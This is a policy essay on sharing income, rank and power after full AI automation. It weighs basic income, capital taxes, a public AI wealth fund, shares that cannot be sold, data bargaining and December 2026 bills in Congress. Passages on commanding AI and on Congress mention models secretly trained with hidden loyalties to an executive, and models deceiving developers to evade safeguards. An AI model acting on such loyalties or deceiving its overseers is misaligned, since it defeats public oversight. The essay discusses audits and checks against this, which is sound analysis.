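Under a basic income, a government pays everyone the same amount with no conditions. Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4 trillion, or an eighth of GDP. If the economy grew tenfold, the same payments would cost little more than 1% of GDP, so the expense, which is a serious objection now, would be a weak one after full automation.

The bigger worry is that whoever pays can stop paying. Alaska invests part of its oil money in a fund of over $89 billion, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state supreme court upheld the veto the next year. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has mostly approved less.

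Alaskans can at least vote to protect their interests, but their right to vote does not come from the dividend. A basic income gives people some leverage while they still have jobs, because they can afford to quit, but they lose that leverage once nobody needs their work.

### Taxing large fortunes

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel recommend taxing capital at higher rates for larger fortunes, because the rich will otherwise keep pulling ahead. A flat rate would do little to stop them. Suppose two fortunes grow by 5% and 9% a year, because one owner reinvests half of a 10% return and the other reinvests 90%. If both pay 2% of their wealth in tax, the growth rates drop to 3% and 7%, and the gap widens about as fast as before. To stop it from widening, the government would have to take about four percentage points more from the faster-growing fortune every year. At a 30%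 return, it would have to take twelve points more. (The calculation ignores what the government does with the revenue.)

Such a tax discourages saving. Trammell and Patel expect this to do more damage after full automation than it does today, because growth would then come largely from accumulating capital. They would accept slower growth to limit inequality. In a simple model of a fully automated economy, a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not slow growth. But ownership of capital, and the power that goes with it, would still become more concentrated.

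They see inheritance as an especially good target for taxation. Roughly half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should deter saving less than taxing the living would. The government could use the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn. Inheritance taxes would work less well if the rich lived for centuries.

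The main difficulty with taxing capital is that it can leave. An owner with equal investments in two countries can respond to a higher tax in one by making all new investments in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of his capital after most of a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. He can also let his old machines in the high-tax country wear out, which would not take long with AI chips. Factories that need no workers could go almost anywhere, including the open sea and space.

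Countries would therefore have to agree on the tax. In a modest precedent, the United States threatened in 2010 to tax payments to foreign banks at 30% if they hid American account holders, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But Switzerland needed access to the American economy far more than the United States needed Swiss banks. A tax haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments catch cheats and make their threats believable.

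Land cannot be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But if a field earns its owner $100 a year and the tax is $110, nobody will want to own it. A tax on natural resources can raise no more than the resources earn, currently about 5% of world income.

A government could also require the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law requires charitable foundations to spend 5% of their assets. If wealth earned a 30% return, a 5% minimum would have little effect, because a fortune could still grow by 25% a year and double in about three years. Holding its growth to 5% would require a 25% minimum. The rule is simple, and politicians would not have to call it a tax, but it would slow economic growth for the same reason a capital tax would. Owners might also pass off investments as spending, for example by paying for research.

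A spending minimum could make political inequality worse. A very rich person who must spend a quarter of their fortune every year might buy newspapers and fund candidates. The rule would be safer if combined with strict limits on political spending.

### Public ownership

A government could help more people become owners of capital instead of taxing existing owners. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely and making it easier for fast-growing firms to list on the stock market. Some firms will list without a new law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. These measures help only people who have savings to invest.

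Sanders's bill, introduced in June 2026, would make everyone an indirect owner of AI companies. Any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would have to give half its stock to a public fund, and companies with other businesses would have to split those businesses off. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and distribute 5% of its value each year. That is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American.

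The bill also aims to protect agency. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and could try to block decisions that hurt the public. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also calls for the government to have equal representation on the companies' boards.

Paying the dividend may conflict with keeping the votes. Fast-growing companies often pay their shareholders nothing. If the AI companies did the same, the fund would have to sell about 5% of its shares every year to pay its dividend, and its stake would fall from 50% to 30% after ten years. It could keep the shares only by paying people less or finding the money elsewhere.

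The president would nominate all seven members of the commission from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Despite these sensible precautions, a president with four loyal commissioners could direct half the votes in every large American AI company, which is more control over the industry than anyone has now.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed public funds that would own stakes in AI, but in more general terms than Sanders's bill. Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News say the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its management and control stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same, but it could not stop engineers from starting new companies abroad. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*,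 objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for funds like those in Norway and Alaska. One difference is that oil fields cannot be moved to another country.

In principle, a state could own all the capital. Trammell and Patel point out that it would not have to plan the economy, because AI entrepreneurs could compete while citizens received the income. Incomes could then be perfectly equal, but whoever controlled the state would also control all the capital.

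### Shares that nobody can sell

Governments could avoid concentrating control in a single fund by giving each person a share that cannot be sold. One critic of *AI 2040* proposes this for claims to resources in space. The ban would also have to cover borrowing against a share or leasing it for a thousand years, since either could amount to a sale. Almost every country already bans people from selling their kidneys, and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits.

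Post-Soviet Russia is the standard example of what can go wrong when people can sell their shares. In 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in a state company, put it in an investment fund or sell it. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year, and hardly anyone knew what a voucher was worth. Many people sold theirs to managers and speculators for less than $20.

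A ban on sales would have prevented only part of what followed. In 1995 the Russian government gave a few bankers stakes in some of its most valuable oil and metals companies as security for loans that it never repaid. In the Czech Republic, millions of people put their vouchers in investment funds, and some fund managers looted the companies they controlled. So even a share that nobody can sell is worth little if its owner cannot dismiss the person who manages it.

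The ban would also hurt people with urgent needs. Someone whose share paid $10,000 a year could not use it to raise $100,000 for an operation. Supporters reply that the law also stops people from selling themselves into slavery, however badly they need the money. That comparison seems strained for a claim to a distant galaxy, but it is more reasonable for a share that is someone's only income.

The same critic would also allocate new resources in stages. People might divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth now, and leave each further 1,000 light-years to a later competition or civic process. Our galaxy is a fairly flat disc, so the number of stars within a given distance grows roughly with the square of that distance. The first stage would cover only about 1% of the stars within 10,000 light-years.

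Allocating resources in rounds would let later generations correct mistakes and still have something to win. It would also give people alive today less reason to grab all they can before full automation. But people might copy themselves to claim extra shares, or use what they won early to win every later round. Somebody would also have to stop the first owners from taking the rest. Allocation in rounds resembles what governments do on earth when they lease oil fields or radio frequencies for a fixed period instead of selling them.

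### Limits on who can command AI

Taxes and shares last only as long as somebody enforces them. Several proposals are meant to prevent any small group from using AI to overturn the rules.

One policy is to require approval from several independent people before an AI system does anything drastic, such as using force inside the country. If an order needs three approvals and each approver has an 80% chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that all three approve one is 0.2³, or less than 1%. The drawback is that the rule also blocks some legitimate orders, about 14% of them if each approver wrongly refuses 5%.

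The calculation assumes that the three decide independently. If one leader appoints them all and they always agree, the chance that an illegal order goes through is back up to 20%. The protection also depends on whose consent the rule requires. It takes two officers to launch an American land-based nuclear missile, but the president can order the launch without anyone's consent, so the rule guards against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. Governments could add a further check by using AI systems from rival developers, so that one company's hidden loyalties would not be enough to get an illegal order through.

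Developers could also train AI systems to follow the law instead of one person's orders. This would protect people only if the law itself protects them. In a dictatorship, these systems would reliably enforce the dictator's decrees, and an elected government could legalize an order before giving it. Someone also has to decide what is legal when the courts have not ruled. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic permit "any lawful use" of Claude would have left much of that judgement to the government.

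Neither safeguard is much use if the developer has secretly trained the system to obey its chief executive. To catch this, outside auditors would inspect how a company trained a model, test it for hidden loyalties, and confirm that the model in use is the one they examined. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Auditors looking for accidents may miss a loyalty that somebody has deliberately hidden. Even if they find it, a court or legislature must still be able to act on the finding.

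### Bargaining over data

Ordinary people might also gain new leverage by withholding information that AI companies need. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should negotiate as groups over this information.

Publishers that bargain alone have almost no leverage, because copying information costs next to nothing and competition drives its price towards zero. Suppose an AI company would earn an extra $100 million from one good archive of medical reporting, and ten publishers own archives that are about equally useful. Each publisher knows the company can go to the other nine, so they may end up selling for very little. If all ten bargain together, they can ask for most of the $100 million. They could also demand that the company limit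 how it uses their work and report what it does with it.

The authorities could see this as price-fixing, so Vincent and colleagues want American regulators to state that such groups do not violate antitrust law. They concede that powerful groups of workers could themselves become harmful cartels. The groups would also need better methods for measuring how much a particular dataset improves a model, and a way to stop companies from taking the data without permission.

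Vincent and colleagues prefer this to relying on regulation, because AI companies have a lot of political influence and governments find it hard to coordinate across borders. They also doubt that open models would spread power widely, since the people with the most capital would still gain the most from using them.

Data bargaining, like a strike, works only while companies need what people withhold. AI companies have already copied much of the existing information, so people would have to bargain mainly with new information. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to get worse, or to improve more slowly, if people stop contributing. They may be right about current systems, but AI that ran its own experiments and learned from the results would depend on people much less. Data bargaining therefore seems most useful for winning lasting rights in the next few years, before people lose this leverage.

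### What Congress was considering in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, none of the three serious proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Two Republicans led the original version in July, and Trahan cosponsored it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, the revised bill had no formal Republican backer.

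The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let them ban fully automated research. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months.

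None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe directly targets concentration of power. The bills mainly concern models that cause disasters or escape control. For example, a July summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists the "critical safety incidents" that the bill covers, including the theft of a model, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. An executive secretly training a model to obey him personally would not clearly count as any of these until the harm was done.

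The SAFE AI Act might still help indirectly. Evaluators inside a company would be more likely to notice a hidden loyalty, and a limit on the pace of progress would make it harder for one company to build a decisive lead. But all three bills would also give the executive branch power over which models companies may release. A president could abuse that power to punish a company that refused his demands, which looks more plausible after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

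Sanders's bill targets private control of AI most directly. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### What each policy would protect

The judgements below assume case A, in which people still control AI systems. In case B, taxes and shares would be worth only what the AI systems allowed. Audits and human oversight would therefore matter most, but only if they came early enough to prevent the loss of control.

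| Policy | Income | Rank | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Strong, while the payer keeps paying | Weak: narrows gaps but leaves the order unchanged | Weak: recipients cannot stop a cut |
| Progressive taxes on capital and inheritance | Moderate: can fund payments if capital stays | Strong: slows the largest fortunes | Moderate: leaves the rich less to spend on politics |
| Spending minimum | Weak: pays most people nothing directly | Strong: stops big savers from pulling away | Uncertain: the rich might spend more on politics |
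| Public wealth fund | Strong, if the companies do well | Moderate: takes half of the owners' stock | Uncertain: depends on who votes the shares |
| Shares that nobody can sell | Strong: holders cannot lose them in a bad deal | Moderate: sets a minimum but no maximum | Moderate: holders need control over managers |
| Allocation in stages | Weak at first: most resources wait | Strong: latecomers can still rise | Moderate: later generations get a say |
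| Approval by several parties | None directly | None | Strong, if the approvers are independent |
| AI that follows the law | Indirect: protects payments that the law guarantees | None | Strong, if the majority can still change the law |
| Audits | None directly | None | Moderate: somebody must act on the findings |
| Bargaining over data | Moderate, for people whose data AI companies need | Weak: favours those with valuable data | Strong at first, then fades as AI needs people less |
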